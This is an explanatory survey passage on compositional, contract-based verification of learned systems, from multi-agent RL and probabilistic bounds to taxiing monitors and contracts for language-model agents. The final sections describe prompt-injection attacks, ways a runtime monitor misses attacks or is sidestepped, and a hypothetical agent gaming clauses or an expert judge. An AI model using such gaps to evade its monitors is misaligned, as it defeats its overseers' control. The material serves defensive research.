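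In the theory, contracts also permit reuse. A policy with which the knight presses the first yellow plate remains valid whichever route the team takes afterwards. In the experiments, the program started from a policy trained for one occurrence of an event when it learned another, but it trained and tested the policy again, so no new combination received a guarantee without new work on its components. The second occurrence may have a different start set, so evidence about the first does not automatically apply.

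### Idle agents and measured results

All of this depends on the assumption that idle agents neither change the environment nor interfere with active ones. Klukas and Neary let the team work on only one event at a time, and every agent not working on it follows an "idle policy". In Chess-Maze, an idle piece stays where it is and holds down any plate it is standing on, which is how two plates can be down at once. It never blocks another piece, because pieces may share a square. Warehouse robots cannot share floor space, so a parked robot could block an aisle and invalidate another robot's contract. The assumption also excludes the simultaneous choices that the certified shields of Adalat and colleagues are designed for.

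Training a separate policy for each piece makes the learning problem much smaller. Chess-Maze has 16 × 21 = 336 squares, so three pieces have up to 336³, or almost 38 million, joint positions. A policy for one piece needs to consider only that piece's position and the state of the plates and gates. Klukas and Neary store each policy as a table with a value for every state and action, so their method uses no neural networks.

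Klukas and Neary compared their method with three other training methods on three benchmarks. In Cooperative Buttons, three agents press buttons on a 10 × 10 grid, and in Four Buttons, two agents do the same. In Asymmetric Advantages, two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a 5 × 9 kitchen. They trained their method five times on each benchmark with different random seeds, and it reached 100% success in the final evaluations. Teams trained with the other methods were less consistent but sometimes finished in fewer steps, as expected, because their agents could act at the same time.

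The 100% is a test result. During training, the program estimated each skill's success rate from 128 runs, and Klukas and Neary state that these estimates are not certified minimums. A certified minimum would have to hold from every state in the start set. These grids are small enough that a probabilistic model checker could probably calculate each skill's exact success rate from every start state, which would replace the estimates with proven values.

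Klukas and Neary also report that the other methods took about 7 to 11 times as long. This figure refers to training time, not verification time. It comes from separate short runs with three seeds, not five:

| Benchmark | With contracts (seconds) | Other methods (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Buttons | 1.10 | 10.20 to 10.77 |
| Four Buttons | 1.89 | 14.09 to 15.70 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 132.02 | 1,368.63 to 1,447.00 |

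Contracts may not explain all of the difference, because the other methods trained neural networks, which take longer to update than a table. The runs also stopped after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the team had learned its task, and the methods counted steps differently. Klukas and Neary say that the times measure how long the implementations take to run, not how long they take to reach a given success rate.

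## What is left of a guarantee that holds only with some probability?

In the labyrinth program of Neary and colleagues, a route of five skills had to succeed with a probability of 0.95, and each skill with a probability of 0.99. That was enough because 0.99⁵ is about 0.951. A longer route would have needed better skills. If each skill succeeds with a probability of at least 0.99, the lower bound for a sequence of twenty is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and for a hundred it is about 0.37. To keep 0.99 for a sequence of twenty, each skill needs about 0.9995, which allows one failure in 2,000 attempts instead of one in 100.

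### When to multiply and when to add

Multiplying the probabilities is valid if every skill succeeds with at least the stated probability from every state in its start set, whatever happened earlier in the run. The failures don't have to be independent. With a bound of 99% per skill, at least 99% of runs complete the first skill. At least 99% of those complete the second, whatever mix of permitted states they start it in, because the bound holds for each state. At least 98.01% of all runs therefore reach the third skill, and so on.

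Adding the failure probabilities gives a slightly weaker bound than multiplying the success probabilities, but it requires weaker assumptions. If each of twenty skills fails in at most 1% of the runs of the whole sequence, then at most 20% of the runs contain a failure, so at least 80% succeed. This holds however the failures are related. Suppose a warehouse has 100 equally common kinds of floor, and each of the twenty skills always fails on one kind, a different one for each skill. Each skill works on 99 of the 100 kinds, but the sequence succeeds on only 80. Multiplying would give 0.82, which is too high. Multiplication is not valid here because the floor is part of the state, and a skill that starts on the wrong floor always fails.

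The stricter requirement for long sequences means that each skill needs more tests. If a skill passes n independent tests without a failure, its success probability is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. Establishing a probability of 0.99 takes 688 tests, and establishing 0.9995 takes 13,813, or about 276,000 for twenty skills. Testing one complete sequence of twenty skills 688 times would also establish 0.99 for that sequence, with fewer than 14,000 executions of single skills. Testing the skills separately takes about twenty times as many executions, so it is worthwhile only if the results apply to many other sequences.

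### Success on average

Such test results may not carry over because, like the estimates for the labyrinth skills, they are averages over the tested start states. Suppose a docking skill's start set extends 10 cm from the centre line. Its policy always succeeds from up to 9.9 cm and fails from farther out, so its success rate is 99% in a test with start distances spread evenly over the 10 cm. The preceding skill drives the robot along one wall and always stops between 9.9 and 10 cm from the centre line. These positions are in the docking skill's start set, so the preceding skill fulfils its contract every time. Multiplying the two success rates gives 1 × 0.99 = 0.99, but the robot never docks.

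Adding the failure probabilities does not help either, because the docking skill fails in every run of the combined system, not in 1% of them. The first skill's training might not prevent this, because every state in its end set counts as a success, and a policy rewarded for finishing quickly may well stop just inside the edge of that set.

A weaker bound still holds if the two distributions are similar. If the preceding skill produces no group of start states more than k times as often as the test did, the failure rate is at most k times the measured one. With k = 2, the docking skill would fail in at most 2% of runs. In the example, k is at least 100, so the bound is at least 100% and doesn't rule out any failure rate.

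An engineer could instead test the docking skill from the states in which the preceding skill actually stops. But that result applies only to this pair, and perhaps only to one longer sequence, since earlier skills may affect where the preceding skill stops. A library of 50 skills has 125,000 sequences of three. A result has to hold from every start state if the skills are to be reused in any order.

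Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues prove bounds of this kind in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023). Alongside the policy for each step of a task, they train a second network that assigns a non-negative number V to every state. For a success probability of 0.99, V must be at most 1 in every start state and at least 100 in every unsafe state. The expected value of V must also fall by at least a fixed amount at every time step until the robot reaches the end set or V reaches 100.

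If a quantity V starts at 1, never becomes negative and falls on average, it can reach 100 in at most 1% of runs, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. V also cannot keep falling forever, so the other runs reach the end set. To guarantee a probability of 0.9995, V would have to be at least 2,000 in the unsafe states.

Because V is at most 1 throughout the start set, the bounds for successive skills can be multiplied. This also compounds any looseness in the bounds, so Žikelić and colleagues derived a tighter bound from the same certificate. They tested the method on a simulated nine-room maze with random disturbances. The method requires a mathematical model of the robot's motion and the disturbances.

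### A triple with probabilities

For components that run at the same time, the usual model is a probabilistic automaton. In each state, several actions may be possible, and the model does not specify which one happens. Once an action happens, fixed probabilities determine the next state. An adversary is a rule that makes all of these choices between actions, possibly at random. A property holds with probability at least p if its probability is at least p under every adversary.

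*Compositional probabilistic verification through multi-objective model checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013) attaches probabilities to both the assumption and the guarantee. The triple ⟨A⟩≥a M ⟨G⟩≥g is true if G holds with probability at least g under every adversary of M that makes A hold with probability at least a. The first version, from 2010, covered only safety properties. The 2013 version also covers liveness properties and expected values, such as an assumption that a request arrives within five seconds on average.

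Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Automated Learning of Probabilistic Assumptions for Compositional Reasoning*, illustrate the triple with a controller that switches off a device. The controller should send a warning and then a shutdown command, but with probability 0.2 it omits the warning. A device that receives no warning fails to shut down correctly 10% of the time, so the system fails with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A compositional proof assumes that a warning precedes the shutdown command with probability at least 0.8. Its premises are that the controller satisfies this assumption and that, under this assumption, the device fails with probability at most 0.02.

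To check the premise about the device, the tool looks for an adversary that respects the assumption but makes the device fail with probability above 0.02. Let q be the probability that the adversary sends the shutdown command without a warning. The device fails with probability 0.1q, and the assumption limits q to 0.2, so the failure probability is at most 0.02 and the premise holds. Larger components have more unknowns, but the constraints remain linear, so the check is a linear program that can be solved in time polynomial in the sizes of the component and of the automata for the properties.

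Adding the failure probabilities would give a much weaker result. The controller omits the warning in 20% of runs, and counting all of these as failures would give a guarantee of only 0.8. The triple gives 0.98 because it includes the device's behavior without a warning.

### Why probabilistic assumptions are harder to learn

Feng and colleagues point out that the probabilistic rule, unlike the ordinary one, is incomplete, so there may be no suitable assumption for proving a true property. Suppose a sorting machine leaves a parcel intact with probability 0.7, dents it with probability 0.2 and crushes it with probability 0.1. A packing machine jams on every crushed parcel and on half of the dented ones, so it jams with probability 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

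No single assumption of the form ⟨A⟩≥a is enough to prove this. If we assume only that at most 10% of parcels are crushed, the other 90% might all be dented, and the machine could jam 55% of the time. If we assume only that at least 70% are intact, the other 30% might all be crushed, and it could jam 30% of the time. Together, the two assumptions give an upper bound of exactly 20%. The 2013 version of the triple allows assumptions to be combined this way, but the learning method of Feng and colleagues looks for a single assumption.

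An incomplete rule has no weakest assumption for L* to learn, but Feng and colleagues still use L* to propose the automaton for A. The tool then computes the highest probability with which the first component guarantees A and checks whether that probability is high enough for the second. Even an unsuccessful proposal yields lower and upper bounds on the true probability that the system satisfies the property, so the search is useful even if it stops early.

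Membership queries can mislead the learner, because sequences that are harmless separately may be harmful together. For example, a device might toss a coin and then accept *left* or *right*, breaking on *left* after heads and on *right* after tails. An environment that always performs *left* breaks it half the time, and so does one that always performs *right*. If the property allows the device to break half the time, both sequences pass the query. But an assumption that allows both lets an adversary wait for the toss and then choose the action that breaks the device every time. Counterexamples can also consist of several runs instead of one. If the tool cannot produce a counterexample, the search ends with the best bounds found so far.

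In experiments with two components, learning with L* was faster than the probabilistic model checker PRISM on only two of 15 models. Giving every component its own assumption worked better on large systems. Feng and colleagues modelled the Mars rover's arbiter with a small chance that a message withdrawing permission gets lost. With five users and five resources, the arbiter and the property together had about 266 million states. PRISM ran out of memory, while the compositional proof took 65 minutes, and its largest assumption had four states. But on a client-server model with seven clients, the same method took 165 seconds and PRISM took 1.7 seconds.

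*Learning-based Compositional Verification for Synchronous Probabilistic Systems* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2011) treats systems without open choices. Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke write in *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012) that the 2011 rule is complete, but that the learning may never end and one of the relations it has to check is undecidable. They therefore use as the assumption a probabilistic automaton that can match every step of the component it replaces, with the same probabilities. This relation is called strong simulation and can be checked in polynomial time. Their rule is complete for the same reason as the ordinary two-component rule.

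The learner now has to find probabilities as well as states. Komuravelli and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always succeed if the counterexamples may contain arbitrary probabilities. Suppose the unknown component performs one action and then continues with some probability λ. Each time the learner guesses λ correctly, an adversarial teacher (the program that answers the learner's queries) can switch to a slightly larger value that still fits all earlier counterexamples.

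Learning always terminates if the teacher copies the probabilities in each counterexample from the actual models, as the paper's checking algorithm does. If the learner must also propose an automaton with the fewest possible states every time, the problem becomes undecidable again.

Termination may still take far too long. If the final assumption has m states and the component has d transitions with at most b outcomes each, the bound on the number of rounds is on the order of m · 2^(d·m^(b+1)). For a four-state assumption and ten transitions with two outcomes each, the exponent is 640. This is a worst case, and a small assumption may turn up much sooner. But Feng and colleagues think strong simulation is usually too strict to permit small assumptions.

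These methods also need exact probabilities, which engineers rarely have for a learned skill. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) deals with models whose probabilities are parameters, and *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) deals with models whose probabilities are uncertain.

### Combining proofs with simulation tests

For many systems with learned components, there is no automaton at all, only a program that engineers can run in a simulator. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool for this case. The user writes a program in the language Scenic that describes how likely different situations are, such as rain or a narrow car ahead, and a simulator plays them out. A contract consists of two temporal formulas. Its probability is the share of runs in which the guarantee holds or the assumption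 fails. The tool accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract:

- **Tests.** The tool runs a fixed number of simulations, counts the successes and calculates a lower bound on the probability at a chosen confidence.
- **Proofs.** The user supplies a proof in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics. If Lean accepts it, the contract has probability 1.
- **Assumptions.** The user states a probability and a confidence, for example from a manufacturer's data sheet.

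To compose two contracts with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the tool adds their failure probabilities, so the composed contract has probability p₁ + p₂ − 1. Addition is appropriate because both probabilities refer to runs of the same simulated system, in which the failures may be related. The tool multiplies the contracts' confidences.

Another operation, the weak merge, reduces the number of simulations needed. If the user has proved a contract for some of the situations, the tool counts those as successes and simulates only the rest.

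The first case study is an emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 metres behind the one in front. The car has a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of their three distance estimates. Vin and colleagues assume that the radar is accurate to within 10 cm if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. If both conditions hold, at least two estimates are accurate, so the median is too. This argument covers about 35% of the situations. A Lean proof shows that the controller brakes fully when the measured distance is too short. Vin and colleagues assume that the brakes work as specified with probability 0.99.

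In the second case study, a drone has to fly along a wall in the wind without coming within a metre of the wall or the floor. Here the proof covers 53% of the situations, those with good satellite reception and moderate wind. Each analysis had eight hours of simulation. The table leaves out runs that the tool rejected as invalid:

| Analysis | Runs simulated | Failures | Runs covered by the proof | Lower bound for the system |
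|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, without sensor guarantees | 3,594 | 220 | 0 | 91.55% |
| Braking, with sensor guarantees | 3,643 | 197 | 1,876 | 94.59% |
| Drone, tested as a whole | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Drone, with the proof | 1,738 | 0 | 1,980 | 99.81% |

The confidence is 99.8% for the braking system and 99.9% for the drone.

Neither analysis of the drone found a failure, so the whole improvement comes from the 1,980 situations that needed no simulation. Testing the whole drone for about 17 hours instead of eight would have given the same bound. The proof therefore saved about half of the simulation time, and would have saved 90% if it had covered 90% of the situations.

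The first braking analysis is already compositional, although Vin and colleagues also describe it as testing the system as a monolith. It tests only the perception system and relies on the same proofs and the same assumption about the brakes for the rest. Its 220 failures are runs in which the distance estimate was off by more than 10 cm at some point, but such an error does not necessarily bring the car too close to the one ahead. Testing the complete car and counting only violations of the 5-metre limit might have given a higher bound than either analysis.

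The two braking analyses also disagree by more than chance can easily explain. Both use the same Scenic program to estimate how often the perception system stays accurate, so their failure rates should be about the same. The estimated rate is 3.6% (197 out of 5,519) with the sensor guarantees and 6.1% in the plain test. With a rate near 3.6%, the plain test's bound for the system would have been around 94.4%, almost as high as the 94.59% obtained with the guarantees. The simulated sensors may not always meet their assumed guarantees, or the two runs may have differed in some other way. If the sensors are the reason, the 94.59% is too high, because it counts some failures as successes.

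Neither case study fully tests a learned system. The simulation models the camera, the braking system's only learned component, as the true distance plus random noise. The bounds also apply only to the simulator, not to a real road.

The proofs themselves need not take long to write. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand, but the AI system Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Using AI-written proofs is safe here because ScenicProver generates each theorem from the contracts and has Lean check the proof.

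Vin and colleagues expect further savings when a component changes, because only that component would need new evidence. This is true of the proofs, which hold in every run, but test results are less certain to remain valid because the components help determine which situations arise. A new controller might follow the car ahead more closely, so the sensors would measure distances that were rare in the old tests. The perception system's measured failure rate might then no longer apply, even though that system had not changed.

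## What happens when the interface carries data, images or language?

Every method so far needed a description of what passes between two components. The communication channel had three interface actions, and the track segments had boxes of positions and headings. A robot that acts on camera images and takes instructions in English has an interface that nobody has described this way. As an interface grows from a few actions to free text, finding an assumption first takes more work, then the search may never end, and finally it becomes unclear what the assumption should be.

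### A million letters

Suppose two components share eight actions, and the assumption's automaton has eight states, counting the error state. The leading term in the bound on L*'s membership queries is kn², where k is the number of letters in the alphabet and n is the number of states, so here it is 8 × 8² = 512. If the components instead share 20 independent on-off signals, the alphabet has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 letters, and the same term is about 67 million. At a thousand queries a second, 512 queries take half a second and 67 million take almost 19 hours, a time that doubles with each further signal.

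Symbolic methods like that of He and colleagues can avoid much of this growth, because one short formula, such as "signals 3 and 7 are never on together", can rule out 2¹⁸ = 262,144 letters.

Some conditions have no small decision diagram. One example is an assumption about the middle binary digit of the product of two numbers, where ten of the signals encode one number and the other ten encode the other. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the diagram for this digit grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order of the variables.

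### Numbers without a limit

When components handle unbounded data, L* may never finish, because the weakest assumption may need infinitely many states.

*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* restores termination in special cases. The method replaces each component with a finite over-approximation, which can do everything the component can and possibly more. The over-approximation stores only whether certain conditions hold, such as x = 0, rather than the value of the variable x. If both premises hold for the over-approximations, they also hold for the real components. If a check fails, the tool looks for spurious runs, much as Bobaru and colleagues do for M₂, and adds conditions that exclude them.

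The example is a channel whose sender reads any natural number x and replaces it with its remainder after division by 5. It then sends an invalid message if x is greater than 5 and a valid one otherwise. The remainder is at most 4, so the sender never sends an invalid message. The first abstraction records only whether x is zero or positive, which is too little to exclude invalid messages. The receiver produces no output for an invalid message, so the tool finds a run that appears to violate the rule that inputs and outputs alternate, but the real sender cannot perform this run. The proof succeeds once the tool also tracks whether x is greater than 5. L* does not have to restart after such a change, because the tool gives it only answers that are correct for the real components.

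The procedure always ends if each component's states fall into finitely many groups, where all states in a group can perform the same actions and move to the same groups. The sender meets this condition because only the remainder matters. A channel that can store any number of messages needs a separate group for each number n of stored messages, because it can deliver exactly n before it must receive another. The tool may therefore keep adding conditions forever.

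The method also allows only finitely many interface actions, though a component may have infinitely many states. It does not handle values that accompany an action. In the example, the interface carries "valid" or "invalid" but not x. An assumption can therefore require an output after every valid message, but it cannot require that the output equal the number sent.

Components in a library need a further step because their future partners are unknown. An assumption computed from an over-approximation alone may be too strict, since it forbids sequences that cause violations only in the over-approximation. To correct this, the analysis also uses an under-approximation, which contains only behavior the component certainly has. An assumption is exactly right for the real component if it forbids every sequence that can cause a violation in the over-approximation and allows every sequence that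 is harmless in the under-approximation.

A continuous quantity, such as a distance in metres, can also take infinitely many values. An engineer can state the assumption as a range, as in the contracts for Corridor and Doorway, or divide the range into intervals and treat each interval as one letter. The intervals make the alphabet finite again, but the assumption cannot distinguish two values in the same interval. Narrower intervals lose less information but produce more letters.

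### Leaving the camera out of the proof

A greyscale image of 200 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible values. A short formula can describe a set that large, so the number of values alone does not rule out an assumption about the image. But nobody knows how to write a formula that specifies which arrays of pixels may show an aircraft three metres left of a centre line, in every kind of light and weather.

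In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues avoid the problem by using a different interface. They study an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network, receives camera images and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A controller uses these two numbers to decide whether to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the taxiway's direction.

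In the two-component rule, M₁ is the controller together with a model of the aircraft's motion, and M₂ is the camera together with the network. Premise 2 would require proving that the network's estimates satisfy the assumption in all conditions, which Păsăreanu and colleagues consider infeasible. They leave out M₂ and compute the weakest assumption for M₁, which describes the sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe. The computation allows for arbitrarily wrong estimates.

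The smallest version of their model divides the taxiway into thirds and the heading into straight, left and right. That gives nine possible estimates, and three of them lead to each command. The assumption has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach:

| Aircraft's position and heading in the model | Commands that keep it safe |
|---|---|
| Middle third, straight | straight, left, right |
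| Middle third, pointing left | straight, right |
| Middle third, pointing right | straight, left |
| Left third, straight | straight, right |
| Left third, pointing left | right |
| Right third, straight | straight, left |
| Right third, pointing right | left |

An estimate is acceptable if it leads to a safe command, even if the estimate is wrong. For example, when the aircraft is in the right third and pointing right, it is acceptable for the network to place it in the middle third, still pointing right, because the controller turns left in either case.

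Păsăreanu and colleagues then divided the taxiway into more intervals and kept the three headings:

| Position intervals | Possible estimates | States of M₁ | States of the assumption | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 21 | 495 | 19 | 0.10 |
| 31 | 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.40 |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

The assumption grows only in proportion to the number of estimates, so a monitor can follow it easily. The time to compute it grows much faster, and was 28 times as long for 303 estimates as for 153. If each of the next two doublings also multiplied the time by 28, the computations would take about 38 minutes and 18 hours. Dividing the heading into 101 intervals as well would produce 10,201 estimates. For such cases, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping estimates that the controller treats alike.

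The assumption can also be used to test the network. If an image is labelled with the aircraft's true position and heading, a developer can check whether the network's estimate is one of those that keep the aircraft safe. This is less strict than requiring the correct answer. Păsăreanu and colleagues list how often one version of the network made each kind of error. By those figures, when the aircraft is in the right third and pointing right, the network gets both values right about 31% of the time, but its estimate is acceptable about 74% of the time. Premise 2 would hold if every estimate passed this test in every situation, but testing can show this only for the images tested.

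### What a run-time monitor can establish

Because nobody can prove premise 2 for the network, Păsăreanu and colleagues check the assumption while the aircraft is moving. A monitor tracks the assumption's states and aborts the run as soon as the network produces an estimate the assumption forbids. The monitor cannot observe the aircraft's true position, so this version of the assumption mentions only the estimates. In the model, the aircraft then never breaks either requirement, whatever the network does. A developer could switch to a different network with the same outputs without needing a new proof.

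The monitor does not guarantee that the aircraft will reach the end of the taxiway. To estimate how often runs would be aborted, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 images and used its error rates to build a probabilistic model of the camera and network. They had developed this technique in a companion study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). For both versions of the network they tested, the probability of an abort approached 1 as the run became longer, but it rose much more slowly for the more accurate version.

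At the published error rates, an abort can happen quickly. When the aircraft is in the middle third and pointing straight, the network estimates a left heading 30% of the time. The controller usually then turns right, which in this coarse model takes the aircraft into the right third, pointing right. There, 26% of the estimates lead to an unsafe command, which makes the monitor abort. Including the less common route to the left, the chance of an abort within the first two estimates is about 8%. This figure does not apply to a real aircraft, because a single turn moves the aircraft less far in a finer model.

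The network also makes more position errors near the edges, where they matter most. By the same error rates, when an aircraft is in the left third, the network classifies it as in the middle third 68% of the time. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) reports a similar pattern for a camera-based taxiing controller, which failed mainly near the edges of the runway. In one simulation, the aircraft left the runway.

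The safety guarantee also depends on the model of the aircraft's motion. The monitor can work out the true position from the estimates only because every command in the model has exactly one result. Suppose a gust of wind pushes the aircraft into the left third while it is pointing left, and the monitor still places it in the middle third. The monitor then permits the command to go straight, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Aborting also has to be safe, and stopping is usually possible on a taxiway but impossible in the air.

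### Contracts for language-model agents

A message of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible values, far fewer than the image has. But TaxiNet reduces every image to two numbers with a fixed meaning, and a message that can contain any request has no comparable summary.

Two papers from 2026 therefore apply contracts to an agent's actions rather than its text. A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things such as send an email or issue a refund. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a fixed list of conditions that a program can check for each call, such as whether the agent has called a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, and how often the agent has used a tool so far. A contract might assume that the environment supplies valid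 authorisation data, require approval before any refund, and limit refunds to $42. If the agent proposes a refund of $50, the paper's system, ContrAgent, blocks the call before it runs.

Twenty such conditions again have 2²⁰ combinations, but the monitor only has to evaluate the one that occurs. After each call, it updates the part of the contract that remains to be satisfied, without ever constructing the whole automaton. In one test this took 0.16 milliseconds per call. A proof about all possible runs would have to cover the other combinations too.

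Xiao and colleagues state one formal result, with a proof sketch. If the assumption holds and the guarantee is a safety property, checking the calls during a run and checking the finished record detect the same violations. They do not prove that an agent will satisfy its contract, and they describe combining the contracts of several agents as future work. The rest of their evidence comes from four benchmarks:

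| Benchmark | Type of test | Size | Result with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench (customer-service procedures) | live | 40 tasks in each of 7 domains | completed 90% of permitted tasks, blocked 98% of forbidden ones |
| AgentDojo (malicious text in tool results) | recorded runs | 22 models | attack success fell from 18.0% to 5.3% |
| R-Judge (unsafe behavior of various kinds) | recorded runs | 571 records | detected 87% of unsafe records |
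| τ²-bench (written company policies) | recorded runs | 4,464 runs | measured violations of 37 rules |

On SOPBench, the same model without safeguards completed 91% of the permitted tasks but correctly stopped only 32% of the forbidden ones. With the rules in its instructions, it stopped 94% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of the permitted ones. When a weaker model was used, the unchanged contracts still blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks, while written instructions alone blocked only 45%. The weaker model completed only 68% of the permitted tasks under the contracts. As with the taxiing monitor, replacing the learned component left the check valid but changed how often the system succeeded.

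Results on recorded SOPBench runs were less favourable. The contracts detected about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs by various models. They detected 55% of 95 unsafe runs by the model used in the live test, so the live tasks may have suited the contracts unusually well. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, and two of the three authors are affiliated with that company.

The AgentDojo result also relied on information that would not exist for a new request. The contracts blocked certain actions if their target, such as an email recipient, came from untrusted text and was not legitimate for the task. Xiao and colleagues took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. Because they used recorded runs, they also could not observe what an agent would have done after a block.

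Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) prove a stronger result in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. Their agent must attach to every tool call a formal proof that the call keeps the contract's clauses true in every case that the models of the tools allow. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid.

In one example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros including fees, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent then receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address. No valid proof exists that this call follows the rules, so it does not run. The agent can divide the budget as it likes instead of having a separate limit on each payment, as long as it proves for each payment that the total stays within 2,000 euros.

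Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's clauses hold at every moment for any agent, even a malicious one. The theorem relies on the proof checker, the Airlock and accurate models of the tools, and it assumes that the agent has no other way to act. They list theorems, a Lean formalisation and reusable tool modules as contributions, but no benchmark results. They develop the method for one agent under one contract, so their work does not yet show how contracts between several agents would combine.

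The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that language-model agents need a probabilistic form of assume-guarantee reasoning to be safe.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

If the agent that issues refunds can also issue vouchers, a contract that limits refunds to $42 does not prevent it from giving a customer a $500 voucher. If the agent has a fixed list of tools, an engineer can consider what each one might do. This no longer works if one of the tools runs arbitrary commands, because countless different commands can have the same effect, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it would have that effect.

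Most of the measured failures are of this kind. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the monitor missed a quarter of unsafe SOPBench runs because it misread events. Giving it perfect information about whether the main action had succeeded raised detection only from 75.1% to 75.4%, so they concluded that the contracts did not cover the remaining violations. On AgentDojo, 82% of the missed attacks involved no malicious tool call, and some of these only changed what the agent told the user. In the other 18%, every argument of the call was a legitimate value. On τ²-bench, they left out policy rules that depend on facts in the company's database, because tool calls alone do not reveal those facts.

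Ciliberto and colleagues distinguish two conditions that a contract must meet to protect anything outside the computer. The first, fidelity, requires the recorded state to remain a correct description of the world. If a hotel charges a fee that the payment tool does not record, the family can spend more than 2,000 euros while the record stays below the limit. The second, adequacy, requires that whenever the record satisfies the clauses, the world it describes is safe. A contract with no clause about cancellation fees could fail this condition even if every entry in the record were true.

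A proof can establish adequacy for a precise definition of "safe", but it can't show that the definition covers everything the family cares about. A capable agent can make such a gap worse. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that an agent optimising within the clauses pushes towards cases where the clauses differ from the intended protection.

A program can check whether a refund exceeds $42, but it has no reliable test for whether a hotel suits a family. For conditions like the second, Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert" when they sign the contract, such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and its verdict counts as true. In the travel example, the expert rates the agency's partner hotel 5 out of 10. The system records the rating, so the agent gets the same answer if it queries again.

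The agent could still look for a hotel that the expert overrates. Suppose the expert wrongly accepts one in 50 unsuitable hotels, and its errors are independent. An agent that submits 50 unsuitable hotels then has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. The theorem would still hold, because it guarantees only that the recorded rating is at least 7. A person could check every action instead, but Ciliberto and colleagues point out that this defeats much of the purpose of delegating the task.

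### Narrower interfaces and what they cost

If an interface is too open for a contract, an engineer can replace it with a narrower one. Suppose two warehouse robots exchange free text, and the engineer replaces it with a form that has five possible requests, 20 shelves, one to ten boxes and an "urgent" mark. The form allows 5 × 20 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 possible messages. For an automaton with eight states, the leading term of the L* bound is then 128,000 queries, which take about two minutes at a thousand queries a second. But a robot can no longer report that a box is leaking. The engineer would have to anticipate leaks and add a yes-or-no field for them, which would double the number of possible messages.

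A small set of messages is not enough if the two sides interpret them differently, as when one robot counts individual items and the other counts boxes. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that contracts are insufficient unless the interface preserves the meaning they depend on. If a perception system leaves a pedestrian out of its description, a planner can reason correctly from that description and still cause a collision. The same can happen if the interface turns an uncertain observation into a definite one.

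Zheng and colleagues therefore want an interface to specify units, coordinate systems, how long a value remains valid, its uncertainty and source, and how a component reports that it cannot determine the value. This would let a monitor detect some failures. They add that some properties cannot be monitored because they depend on hidden physical states or on the future.

Another recommendation is to limit the learned component's authority. A capable learned controller acts while the monitored conditions hold, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when they fail. The simpler controller might only brake, hover or abort a landing. Engineers limit its capabilities so that they can prove what it does.

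In tests by Xiao and colleagues, supervision reduced capability very little. The agent completed 90% of permitted SOPBench tasks with contracts and 91% without them. On AgentDojo, when there was no attack, one model completed 71.8% of tasks with contracts and 72.6% without them. The agent had the tools it needed for these tasks, so the figures leave out a larger potential loss from jobs that require an unlisted tool or messages that do not fit the form.

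Zheng and colleagues expect such interfaces to reduce the work that updates require, as refined contracts do, provided a new component also preserves the meaning of what it exchanges. This is a research goal, and their paper reports no new measurements. Nobody appears to have measured how much verification work contracts save when components exchange free text or can use any tool. The live tests on 280 SOPBench tasks measured how well a monitor supervised one agent at a time and did not involve verifying a combination of agents.
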